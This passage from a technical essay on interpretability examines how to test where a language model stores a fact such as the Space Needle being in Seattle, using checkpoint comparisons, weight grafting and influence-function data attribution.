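- *One site.* $S$ holds the association, and nothing else of its size does.
- *Interchangeable copies.* $S$ holds it, but so does at least one other site, and any of them is enough. Hochman and colleagues found alternative sets of layers that could produce most of the facts they studied, though they could not tell whether the model uses these when nobody intervenes. A copy may therefore be an idle backup.
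- *A spread computation.* Several layers each carry out a step, and none of them has the association by itself.
- *Separate encodings.* $S$ serves one question format and other weights serve the rest, as Elhelo and colleagues suspect. These are not copies, because one encoding cannot stand in for another.
- *A relay.* $S$ passes on or amplifies what other weights supply.

It can be hard to tell whether a group of layers helps compute a fact or only relays it. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words and does not have to work from left to right. They masked the subject and restored parts of the clean run at its position. Restoring the MLP outputs of the first nine layers recovered 92% of the lost probability, against 21% for a group of eight late layers. When they restored the early outputs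 but held the late ones at their corrupted values, recovery fell to 15%. They conclude that the early layers are the source of the fact and the late layers a conduit for it.

The numbers fit that reading, but they would also fit a computation that needs both groups of layers. If the late layers only relay what the early layers supply, they should do so for any fact, so one could test whether they pass on "Rome" just as reliably when the early layers supply it. The computation in the early group is probably itself spread across components. Restoring only the first layer's attention recovered 24%, restoring only the next eight MLP layers recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%.

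The next table gives what each hypothesis predicts for the tests in the following sections, supposing that each test works perfectly.

| Test | One site | Interchangeable copies | Spread computation | Separate encodings | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare weights before and after learning | $S$ changes | $S$ and the other copies change | $S$ and other layers change | $S$ changes when the model learns to answer in that format | Little change in $S$ tied to this fact |
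| Trace the fact to training documents | Documents on the Space Needle act mainly through $S$ | They act through every copy | They act through several layers | Those resembling the format act through $S$ | They act mainly through other weights |
| Remove $S$ | "Seattle" disappears | "Seattle" survives | "Seattle" disappears | It disappears in one format | It disappears, often along with other facts |
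| Put $S$'s weights into a checkpoint without the fact | "Seattle" appears | "Seattle" appears | No effect | It appears in one format | No effect |
| Give $S$'s output the value it has for the Colosseum | "Rome" | "Seattle", or a mixture | Often neither city clearly | "Rome" in one format | "Rome" |
| Remove $S$ and ask for the state that contains the Space Needle's city | Wrong answer | Right answer | Wrong answer | Right answer if another encoding serves this question | Wrong answer if the question uses the relay |

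Removal alone cannot distinguish a single site from a spread computation or a relay, and swapping in the Colosseum's value cannot distinguish it from a relay. Removal and weight transplantation together can, in principle, distinguish a single site from all four rival hypotheses, because a single site is the only case in which "Seattle" both disappears on removal and appears after the transplant in every format. A real model may well fit a mix of the hypotheses, for example if it has two copies of the fact, each spread over several layers.

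### How much a successful test counts

The factor of about 1.03 for a successful edit, in the rough illustration above, was a likelihood ratio. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, evidence bears on rival hypotheses entirely through such ratios. For a storage claim, the ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{test succeeds} \mid \text{the site holds the fact})}{P(\text{test succeeds} \mid \text{the fact is elsewhere})}$$

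and multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

In a hypothetical example, an easy test succeeds 95% of the time if the site holds the fact and 90% of the time if the fact is elsewhere, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.06. A selective test succeeds 80% and 10% of the time, so its ratio is 8. If the claim is initially 10% likely (odds of 1 to 9), success on the easy test raises its probability to 10.5%, while success on the selective test raises it to 47%. Passing the easy test is much weaker evidence, even though a true claim passes it more often.

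A failure also has a likelihood ratio. For the easy test it is 0.05/0.10, so failing halves the odds. A failure on this kind of test is more informative than a success, and editing at many sites appears to be such a test.

Control sites provide an estimate of the ratio's denominator. If the test succeeds at 10 of 100 control sites, the denominator is about 10%. The numerator is harder to estimate because it requires sites known to hold a fact, which is one reason to plant facts in known weights. A single denominator can also mislead, because "elsewhere" covers several rival explanations. A relay would pass the removal test about as often as a true storage site, so a success is hardly evidence against a relay, even if it is strong evidence against copies. Few randomly chosen control sites will be relays, so the controls can make the test look more selective than it is.

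We can multiply the ratios of several tests only if the tests are independent under each hypothesis. This means that once we know whether the fact is at the site, the result of one test gives no further information about the result of another. Two independent successes with a ratio of 8 each give a combined ratio of 64, which raises a claim from 10% to 88%. But suppose both tests share a flaw, such as a probe that picked the site by responding to the word "Needle". If the fact is elsewhere and the flaw has let the site pass one test, the site will probably pass the other too. Suppose the probability of this is 90%, and a true site that has passed one test also has a 90% chance of passing the other. The first success still raises the claim from 10% to 47%, but the second multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, and leaves the claim at 47%.

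Wang and Veitch suspected this kind of dependence in their own first experiment, where they used the same activations to choose the attention heads and to make the edit. Tests can also share a weakness without sharing data. Removing a site, restoring its activations and swapping in the Colosseum's value all give a positive result at a site that only relays the fact, so passing all three does almost nothing to rule out a relay, and a single test of the weights would do more.

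### Does "where" have an answer?

A fact in a neural network may have no particular location. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) states a common version of this objection, that transformers spread information about any concept across millions of weights, which makes it fundamentally difficult to isolate the components that encode a specific fact. The two-landmark matrix seems to confirm this on a tiny scale, because each of its four entries combines information about the Space Needle and the Colosseum.

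But that matrix is also the sum of two rank-one parts, one for each landmark. With the keys at right angles, subtracting the Space Needle's part leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & -0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & -0.6\\2.4 & -1.8\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix sends the Space Needle's key to $(0, 0)$ and the Colosseum's to $(1, 3)$, as before. So one rank-one part of the original matrix holds the Space Needle fact, but no single entry does. The location depends on the unit, but once we have chosen a unit and a budget, the answer no longer depends on our choices. In the two-matrix counterexample, a rank-one part of $W_1$ held the fact and no part of $W_2$ did.

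The claim that a fact is "distributed" can be tested in the same way. An experimenter can remove one rank-one part, then ten, then a hundred, each time checking whether this does more damage than removing control sites of equal size. If no site within the size budget causes more damage than its controls, the fact is distributed relative to that unit and budget.

The objection does show how such a claim can become empty. With a large enough budget, the site can be the whole model. And in any layer, for any key, some rank-one part of the matrix produces the matrix's entire output for that key, so finding such a part in layer 12 does not show that the fact is stored there. Removing it must also change the model's answer more than removing the corresponding part of other layers does. Wang and Veitch describe a range of possible standards. The weakest is nearly a tautology, requiring only that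 an edit at the site can change the behaviour, while the strongest requires the site to be unique, or at least necessary. They allow that there may be useful standards in between, but see none under which a site could count as the location if a randomly chosen one does just as well.

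## Dating when the fact was learned and comparing the weights before and after

A language model starts training with random weights, which don't encode where any landmark is. If the finished model places the Space Needle in Seattle, training changed the weights to make that possible, and that change is part of the difference between an early checkpoint and a late one. This suggests that researchers can look for where the fact is stored, without editing the weights, by finding when the model learned it and comparing the weights from before and after.

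The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a model whose developers have published its checkpoints and the order of its training data.
2. Decide what score will count as having learned the fact.
3. Put the test questions to every checkpoint and plot the score.
4. Test the proposed site at the same checkpoints, for example by activation patching, and see whether it begins to supply the city when the score rises.

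### What counts as learned

Suppose the model's score for the Space Needle is 0.55, 0.74, 0.62, 0.83, 0.76, 0.91, 0.84 and 0.93 at eight successive checkpoints. With a threshold of 0.7, the score first exceeds the threshold at the second checkpoint and stays above it from the fourth. A threshold of 0.8 moves those two dates to the fourth and sixth checkpoints, and 0.9 moves them to the sixth and eighth. Real scores fluctuate in much the same way, so an experimenter should choose the dating rule beforehand and check whether the conclusion holds under a different one.

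The threshold must exceed what a model could score without knowing anything about the subject. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on biographies of invented people and calculated a "no-knowledge baseline", the best performance possible for a model that knows how common each answer is but nothing about any individual. For the Space Needle, the baseline would be the best performance possible for a model that knows how often each city follows "is in downtown" but has never learned about the tower. Zucchet and colleagues also tested each person's details in sentence patterns that had not been used for that person in training, because otherwise the curve might only show that the model had memorized a sentence.

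Dating a fact from several wordings requires a rule for combining them. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) counts a fact as learned once the model correctly answers at least one question that links the subject to the answer. Requiring a correct answer for every wording would give later dates. It is safer to plot a curve for each wording and see whether the curves rise together.

The date also cannot be more precise than the spacing of the checkpoints. OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, has checkpoints every 500 training steps early on and every 1,000 later. Five hundred steps cover about two billion tokens, and a model's knowledge of a fact can change a lot in that time.

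### Why a fact may have no single date

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how OLMo learned new facts during training. They wrote passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and added them to the otherwise unchanged training data when they resumed training from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They inserted some passages ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time, and others only once. After every step, they measured the log-probability that the model gave to the correct endings of 1,800 test sentences. A third of these repeated a sentence from a passage, a third paraphrased one, and a third required combining several sentences.

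The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then sank until the next one. It peaked a few steps after the exposure because the optimizer carries part of each update into the following steps. Jumps were largest for repeated sentences and smallest for combined ones. They were also bigger when the model saw the identical passage ten times than when it saw ten paraphrases, but the model forgot the identical passage faster, and after 2,000 steps the two groups were at a similar level. The share of the gain that survived fell in proportion to the logarithm of elapsed time, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

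On this account, a model learns a fact by accumulating many small gains and losing part of each. If mentions are too far apart, the losses cancel the gains and the model never learns the fact. If they are frequent enough, the total eventually becomes large enough for the model to produce the answer. The Space Needle must appear very many times in a large corpus. The checkpoint at which "Seattle" first ranks highest is then just where the total became large enough, and the documents immediately before it need not have contributed more than earlier ones. Five of the jumps that Chang and colleagues recorded would also fit between two of OLMo's published checkpoints, and comparing those checkpoints would show only the sum of the jumps.

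Relating such totals to real facts requires knowing when the model was trained on text about each subject. Searching the training data for a name is a crude way to find out, because a search for "Space Needle" misses passages that call it "the tower", and a search for "Buffalo" returns both the city and the football team. Gottesman and colleagues therefore labelled the people, places and things mentioned throughout English Wikipedia, including mentions by pronoun or description. They then trained 12 models on it, with up to a billion weights each, and saved about 4,000 checkpoints in all. For any pair, such as the Space Needle and Seattle, researchers can look up every training step that included a passage mentioning both.

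They checked their largest model every 20,000 steps. The model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but it also forgot them more often. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared in more than 1,000 passages, and learned 8% of those that had appeared in ten or fewer. It learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, even though its updates were smallest then. The timing also varied by relation. Learning peaked between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for facts about which country something is in, and between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for facts about religion. So frequency alone does not predict when a model learns a fact. The form of the mentions may be one reason, since the model did better on frequent facts when the passages explicitly named both the subject and the answer.

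### Recognition, recall and loss of access

A model may be able to recognize a correct answer well before it can produce one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught 150 invented facts to eight models from four families, using ten paraphrases of each fact. At every pass through the data, they tested whether each model could give the answer (recall) and tell right answers from wrong ones (recognition). Recognition came first in all eight models. The gap usually closed with more training, except in one small model. Training loss fell smoothly throughout, with no visible change when recognition or recall appeared. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same order when asked about share prices and basketball scores, which are better documented for recent years than earlier ones.

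When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more gradually. When they trained a model on a new answer to an old question, it gave the new answer but often still confirmed the old one as well.

One association that slowly strengthens could produce both dates, because saying yes to "Seattle" takes less information than picking it from the whole vocabulary. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model stores the fact twice, but it affects the choice of the "before" checkpoint. If that checkpoint already recognizes Seattle, its weights contain part of the association, and a comparison with a later checkpoint will show only the rest.

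A worse problem is that recall can begin without further learning of the fact. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave two copies of a small model the same training on 1,000 invented capitals, all in the form "The capital of X is Y." Before this training, one copy had seen other capitals only in that form, and the other had seen them in five forms, including questions and commands. After it, both copies completed "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. Given "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the first copy was right 0.0% of the time and the second 97.7%. Four times as much training on the capitals did not improve the first copy's score.

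The model had still learned the capitals. When Jang and colleagues replaced its activations just before the answer with those from the familiar wording, its accuracy on the unfamiliar wording rose from 0 to 96.3%. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) derives a similar result mathematically for a simplified model. Training on questions about some facts can enable the model to answer questions about others, if the training covers enough of the phrasings in which the model first saw those facts. A sudden rise in the curve for "City of the Space Needle:" may therefore show when the model learned a prompt format rather than when it learned the fact. If so, comparing the weights before and after the rise will identify the weights that handle the format.

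Dips in recall are equally hard to interpret. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies and then on new people whose details resembled only those in the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered, and then declined slowly. Because the model trained only on the new people during the recovery, it must have kept the old facts through the collapse. Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift that moved the internal vectors of all the old facts in one direction, towards the new answers. When they subtracted the shift, the collapse vanished. A drop in the Space Needle's score between two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the weights have lost the fact, and the lowest point of a dip is a poor baseline for the weights before the fact was learned.

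### Does the site change at the same time?

Once the fact has been dated, the weights from before and after that date can be compared. However, each training step adjusts practically all the weights at once, in response to a batch of text that is mostly unrelated to Seattle. We would therefore expect layer 12 to change when recall appears whether or not it stores the fact. Without controls, such a coincidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

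When a model learns a fact can also depend on components that don't store it. The models that Zucchet and colleagues trained first learned how common each answer was, then went through a long plateau with no visible progress, and finally began to learn facts about individuals. During the plateau, their attention layers were learning to attend to the person's name. To test whether the plateau lasted because these attention patterns had not yet formed, the researchers restarted training from scratch but imposed attention patterns from checkpoints of an earlier run. With patterns from after the plateau, the new run had no plateau. A search for the parts of the network that matured just before recall began would therefore have identified the attention layers, which in this setting help find the facts, instead of the MLP layers, which store them.

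The components that produce a model's answers can also keep changing after the answers have settled. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked factual recall in OLMo-7B across 40 checkpoints from the first 200,000 training steps and compared these with the finished model. They tested facts about 17 landmarks, including the Space Needle. Accuracy first reached 80% at step 25,000 (about 100 billion tokens) for location facts as a group, and at step 70,000 for facts whose answer is a person's name. For each prompt, the researchers worked backwards from the output and kept the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then sorted the components by whether they contributed to text in general, to names, to one relation, or only to a particular answer.

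The number of attention heads in use rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, and the heads that served particular answers changed most. The overlap between the set of these heads at the last of the 40 checkpoints and the set in the finished model was only 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the heads in at least one set were in both. More than 450,000 steps separate those two points, so the low overlap shows turnover over a long period but is little evidence of how fast it happened. MLP layers looked much steadier. Most served text in general throughout, though several shifted towards particular relations at about the time accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this steadiness may come from their method, which treated each MLP layer as one unit and applied a much higher threshold to it than to a head. A layer could look unchanged even if its neurons were completely reorganized. They also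 measured contributions to activations, which cannot distinguish a layer that stores the city from one that relays it.

Comparing the weights directly is better, and in the simplest case it works perfectly. Take the two-landmark matrix again. If an early checkpoint has only the Colosseum's part and a later one has both, subtracting the first from the second leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.8 & 2.4\\0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

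which is the Space Needle's part and nothing else. In a real model the same subtraction mixes in everything else that the layer learned in the meantime.

The keys move as well, because earlier layers compute them. Let $W_0$ and $k_0$ be the matrix and the Space Needle's key at the early checkpoint, and $W_1$ and $k_1$ the same at the later one. The change in the layer's output is

$$W_1k_1 - W_0k_0 = (W_1 - W_0)\,k_0 + W_1\,(k_1 - k_0)$$

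The first term comes from this layer's matrix and the second from the layers before it. Suppose the matrix already sends $(0.6, 0.8)$ to Seattle's value because that is the key of another Seattle landmark, and the earlier layers at first give the Space Needle the Colosseum's key, $(0.8, -0.6)$. The model answers "Rome". Training then changes the earlier layers so that they give the Space Needle the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the model answers "Seattle". This layer begins to output the city at the moment the model learns the fact, but its matrix has not changed. What the model learned about the tower is in the earlier layers. Calculating the two terms would reveal this, but repeating activation patching at every checkpoint would not.

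### A matched fact that the model never saw

General improvement is the main thing that any comparison of two checkpoints has to subtract. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, faced the same difficulty in measuring how well models memorize training text, and borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences. Let $Y_c(g)$ be the average log-probability, at checkpoint $c$, of the texts that the model trained on at step $g$, and let $Y_c(\infty)$ be the same for texts that it never trained on. The effect of the training is

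$$\big(Y_c(g) - Y_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(Y_c(\infty) - Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

that is, the improvement on the texts it saw minus the improvement on the texts it did not.

Applying the second bracket to a fact requires a control landmark that is absent from the training data. Suppose the probability of "Seattle" rises from 10% to 30%, a log-probability gain of 1.1, over a stretch of training that includes several pages on the Space Needle. Over the same stretch, the probability of the city assigned to an invented tower rises from 10% to 15%, a gain of 0.4, because the model has become better at predicting where towers are. Only the remaining 0.7 counts as an effect of training on the Space Needle pages.

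The method assumes that the real fact and the control would have improved equally without the training, so the control should match the real fact in its relation, the kind of name and how common the answer is. Lesci and colleagues estimate averages over batches and make no claims about single texts, which suggests using dozens of control landmarks. Real landmarks that could serve as controls are hard to find because a web-sized corpus mentions nearly every landmark. One could use landmarks that first appear late in the data, but only until they appear. A cleaner design is to invent a hundred towers, add a randomly chosen half to the training data, and keep the other half as controls. Because the split is random, the difference between the halves is a causal effect of the added data rather than a coincidence of timing.

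The same subtraction works at the site. Researchers can measure how far the layer's output for the Space Needle's key has moved towards Seattle, then subtract how far its output for an unseen tower's key has moved towards that tower's assigned city. This guards against mistaking general drift in the weights for storage of a fact, but it doesn't show that the model uses what changed.

### Weight grafting

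To find out which changes matter, one can put some of the new weights into the old model. This is called weight grafting. With a mask $\gamma$ that is 1 for the weights to transplant and 0 for the rest, each weight of the hybrid model is

$$\tilde\theta_i = \theta_i^{\text{old}} + \gamma_i\,(\theta_i^{\text{new}} - \theta_i^{\text{old}})$$

Sun and colleagues kept each replacement in place for the whole prompt. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) lets the replacements vary by token position, so the hybrid can use the new weights of one MLP layer while it processes "Needle" and the old weights everywhere else.

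A graft changes only what the chosen layer does with its input and leaves the old model's computation before that layer intact. A layer that only passes along the city from earlier layers should therefore receive no city to pass along. Activation patching cannot isolate a layer in this way, because the copied residual stream includes the output of earlier layers and replaces the old model's own.

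Nief and colleagues used four models with between one and three billion weights: Llama 3.2, Pythia, GPT-2 XL and Gemma 1.1. They generated 1,000 sets of film details for each of three datasets. The first had invented films with real actors, the second had invented films with invented actors, and the third had real films with shuffled casts. They put each set of details into five article-style templates and five shorter ones, mostly questions or single sentences, and fine-tuned the models on the resulting texts, about 10,000 per dataset. They tested recall with prompts to complete, such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable, since the hybrids sometimes ranked a filler such as "the" first.

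In the first experiments they transplanted all the weights, but only at chosen positions.

| Positions that use the fine-tuned weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token of the prompt | Close to that of the fully fine-tuned model, in all four models |
| First actor's name only | Partial; the effect seems strongest in GPT-2 XL |
| Last token only | Partial in Gemma and Llama, much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
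| All except the last token | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |
| All except the name and the last token | Near zero in all four models |

The last row is the complement of the first, and together they give the strongest result, that the new weights are sufficient at those two positions and insufficient everywhere else. Nief and colleagues conclude that the models have two routes to the answer. In the "enrichment" route, the model adds the co-star to the residual stream while it processes the first actor's name. In the "recall" route, it retrieves the co-star just before it answers, even if it processed the name without knowledge of the film. All three datasets gave similar results, and so did a question ending in "named", so the effect isn't specific to the word "with".

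Two routes could rely on a single copy of the fact, because each position passes through all the layers and the same matrix could act at both positions. A graft by position shows where in the prompt the model uses the new weights, but it doesn't identify which weights those are.

For the recall route, Nief and colleagues took this further step. A model trained on "A starred in a movie with B" generally cannot complete "B starred in a movie with", so they compared two models. One was trained on the pairs in both orders and could answer the test prompts. The other was trained only on the unhelpful order, so it had learned the form of such sentences but could not answer. At the last token, the researchers transplanted parts of the first model into the second. In Gemma and Llama, transplanting the MLP layers together with the output matrices, which convert what the attention heads have gathered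 into a vector for the residual stream, worked nearly as well as transplanting all the attention and MLP weights. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Accuracy was considerably lower when they transplanted the MLP layers without the output matrices.

They then built a hybrid from three models, starting with the original pretrained model. At the actor's name and the last token, they used attention weights from the model that knew only the sentence pattern. At the last token, they also used the output matrices and MLP layers from the model that knew the pairs. The hybrid recovered much of the accuracy. So for these films, attention mainly had to learn the task, and the particular pairs went into late MLP layers and output matrices. Meng and colleagues placed facts earlier, in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name. The hybrid result agrees better with the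 enrichment route than with the recall route.

### From fine-tuned films to pretrained landmarks

It is uncertain how far this carries over to the Space Needle. The models learned about the films from ten passes over repetitive text in a few hours of training, but about the Space Needle from scattered mentions over months. Even within the study, each route on its own became weaker when training used a lower learning rate and mixed in ordinary text, though the two together still worked. The same happened when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about twenty recent films. Fine-tuning can also disturb facts the model learned earlier. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, training on new people quickly corrupted the MLP layers' associations for the old ones. A graft from such a model copies the damage along with the fact.

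For a pretrained fact, the natural pair is two checkpoints from the same pretraining run. The fact hardly changes between checkpoints that are close together, but if they are far apart, the rest of the model has changed too. The later checkpoint's matrix may then depend on keys that the older model's earlier layers do not produce, so grafting it into the older model can fail even at the site where the fact is stored. Trying several distances would help, as would adding facts about invented towers to the training data often enough for the model to learn them within a few hundred steps.

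A layer can also pass the test by amplifying a fact stored elsewhere. Suppose the old checkpoint recognizes Seattle as the answer but cannot yet produce it. Grafting in a later layer that has learned to boost weak signals about cities could then bring the answer out. So the old checkpoint should fail at recognition as well as recall. The graft should also leave answers about the unseen towers unchanged and do little for other landmarks, since a general amplifier would help with those too.

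Testing every rank-one part of every layer would be slow. Sun and colleagues screen candidates by multiplying the change in each weight by the gradient of the quantity they want to restore and summing the products, which approximates the effect of a transplant without performing it. They then transplant the best candidates. If transplanting the part of layer 12 named in the storage claim makes the model answer "Seattle" across the test wordings, and transplanting equally large parts from other layers does not, that is far better evidence for the claim than a successful edit, because the transplanted values come from the model's own training rather than from a search for values that produce the answer.

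## Tracing the fact to its training documents

If grafting a part of layer 12 into an older checkpoint makes the model answer "Seattle", training must have changed that part in a way that helps with the answer. The graft doesn't show which training documents caused the change. They may have been about the Space Needle, in which case the weights link this subject to this object. Or the documents may have mentioned Seattle so often that the model now names the city whenever a prompt mentions an American tower. The weights would then hold a general statistic that happens to give the right answer for the Space Needle.

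Training-data attribution, which estimates which training documents caused a given behaviour, can help to tell these cases apart. The strongest support for a storage claim would be evidence that documents about the Space Needle taught the model its answer by changing the proposed site. Researchers have much better evidence on whether such documents taught the model its answer than on whether they did so by changing that site.

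### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

Training documents that state a fact are not necessarily the ones that strongly affect the model's answer, so searching for the fact in the training data may not find its source. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, using a model with eight billion weights and 5,415 facts. For each fact, they ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in several ways. One was BM25, a standard search formula that scores a text by how many of the query's words it contains, counting rare words more heavily. Another was their own method, TrackStar, which estimates influence from the model's gradients (how fast some quantity changes as each weight changes).

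BM25 was better at finding sentences that state the fact, placing at least one in its top ten for 77% of the facts, against 50% for TrackStar. To measure influence, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved sentence and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's top ten sentences raised that probability by 0.90 percentage points on average, and BM25's by 0.41. Even sentences already labelled as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52. A search through the model's own training data, 365 million web passages, gave the same pattern.

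However, this measure favours TrackStar, because an extra training step changes the weights according to the sentence's gradient in the finished model, and TrackStar ranks sentences by much the same gradient. A sentence that states a fact the model has already learned also has little further effect, however much it contributed when the model first trained on it. The experiment therefore identifies the sentences that would change the finished model most, which may not be the ones it learned the fact from.

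The influential passages can still suggest how a model reached its answer. For facts that came up between 100 and 1,000 times in the training data, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one of the two names in it. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. The model had probably guessed from the name. A site that supplies "Addis Ababa" here would then hold an association between Ethiopian names and Ethiopia's capital, rather than a fact about this man. Such guesses seem to matter less in models that are larger or trained for longer, since TrackStar found more passages stating the fact for those models.

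### The influence function

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to retrain the model without it, but nobody can do that for millions of documents one at a time. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect of retraining from a single trained model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) sets out the standard derivation.

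Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss, or penalty for wrong predictions, of a model with weights $\theta$ on document $z$, and let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over all training documents. We assume training found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimize $R$.

1. Give document $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The new best weights $\theta_\varepsilon$ minimize $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$, so the gradient of this sum is zero there: $\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z,\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$.
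2. For small $\varepsilon$ the weights move only slightly. The gradient of $R$ was zero at $\hat\theta$, so at the new weights it is approximately $H(\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.
3. Solving for the movement gives $\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.
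4. If $f$ is any quantity that depends smoothly on the weights, its rate of change as $\varepsilon$ grows is

$$I(z, f) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Most work uses the loss on the right answer as $f$, but *Concept Influence* (2026) makes explicit that any differentiable behaviour can be used. For the Space Needle, a good choice is the log-probability of "Seattle" minus that of "Portland", averaged over the test wordings. The subtraction discounts documents that only make city names in general more likely. A positive score then means that the document makes "Seattle" more likely relative to "Portland".

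A model with two weights can show what the Hessian does. Suppose that raising either weight increases $f$ at the same rate, so that $\nabla f = (1, 1)$. A page about the Space Needle has the loss gradient $(0, -1)$, so training on it raises the second weight. A long page of Seattle restaurant listings has the gradient $(-3, 0)$. Without the Hessian, the scores are 1 for the Space Needle page and 3 for the listings. Now let $H$ be diagonal with entries 10 and 0.5, which means that the rest of the training data constrains the first weight strongly and the second very little. The Space Needle page then scores $1/0.5 = 2$ and the listings score $3/10 = 0.3$, so the ranking reverses.

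### Approximating the Hessian

A matrix $W$ that takes 4,000 neuron activations to 1,000 outputs has four million weights, so its Hessian has 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes this manageable by treating the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs as statistically independent. It then needs only $A$, the average of $kk^\top$ over the keys $k$ that the layer receives, and $S$, the average of $gg^\top$ over the gradients $g$ at its output. These two matrices have about 17 million entries in total. Finally, EK-FAC uses real gradients to correct the scale along each direction.

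For an MLP layer's second matrix, this approximation has a simple reading. The gradient for $W$ at one token is the product $gk^\top$. If $k_*$ is the Space Needle's key and $g_*$ the gradient of $f$ at the layer's output there, then before the final correction the influence of a document through $W$ is

$$-\sum_t \left(k_*^\top A^{-1} k_t\right)\left(g_*^\top S^{-1} g_t\right)$$

with one term for each token $t$ of the document. (This counts only the effect at the last token of the landmark's name.) A token therefore matters to the extent that it gives the layer a key similar to the Space Needle's and also pushes the layer's output in a direction that bears on "Seattle". The matrix $A$ is, up to scale, the $C$ from ROME's formula, and its inverse does the same job in both places, which is to discount similarities that very many keys share.

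TrackStar has to handle 365 million passages, so it compresses the gradients more. It divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, randomly projects the result onto about 65,000 numbers, and applies an approximate Hessian that also discounts whatever the test questions have in common, such as their template. Finally, it scales every gradient to length 1, because otherwise long and irrelevant documents tend to rank highest. Even then, the gradients take up 87 terabytes.

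Better approximations don't make the derivation's assumptions hold. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that training rarely reaches a minimum, and that a neural network's Hessian often has directions in which the loss is flat or curves downward, so the formula isn't well defined. With the usual fixes, the formula estimates something other than the effect of removing a document. Measuring that effect is also a poor way to trace a well-documented fact. If thousands of pages mention the Space Needle, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, although removing them all might erase the fact.

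Other methods follow a document's effect through training step by step, so they don't need to assume that training has reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such estimates with the results of retraining. Existing methods assumed a simpler optimizer than nearly all language models use. Correcting this raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at a low learning rate. But for a fine-tuned Llama model with a billion weights, the corrected method's correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.28 as the learning rate rose twelvefold. Errors also build up with every later step, so documents used early in pretraining are the hardest to trace.

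### Restricting the gradients to the site

To connect documents with a site, Chen, Luo and Pan keep only the part of each gradient that belongs to the site's weights and compute the Hessian for those weights alone. They also replace $f$ with a *probe function* that measures how well the site does its supposed job. In the two-weight example, if the site is the second weight, the Space Needle page has an influence of 2 through it and the restaurant listings have none.

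They tested the method by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. They focused mainly on the *induction head*, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head promotes B when A appears again. In the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 samples from the thousand training steps in which such a head formed. They then repeated those steps, either ignoring the most influential samples (at most 10% of the total) or inserting extra copies of them. Ignoring them delayed or weakened the head, and inserting extra copies made it form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had no such effect. The results were similar for *previous-token heads*, which attend to the token just before the current one.

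These are proper causal tests, and they show that gradients from one small part of a model can identify data that affects that part's development. But the influential samples mainly changed how fast the heads developed. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without them, and one kept developing even when training ignored 95% of all samples. That makes sense for a general skill, which a model can learn from almost any repetitive text (the top samples included XML, LaTeX and gibberish), but a fact about one landmark has far fewer possible sources.

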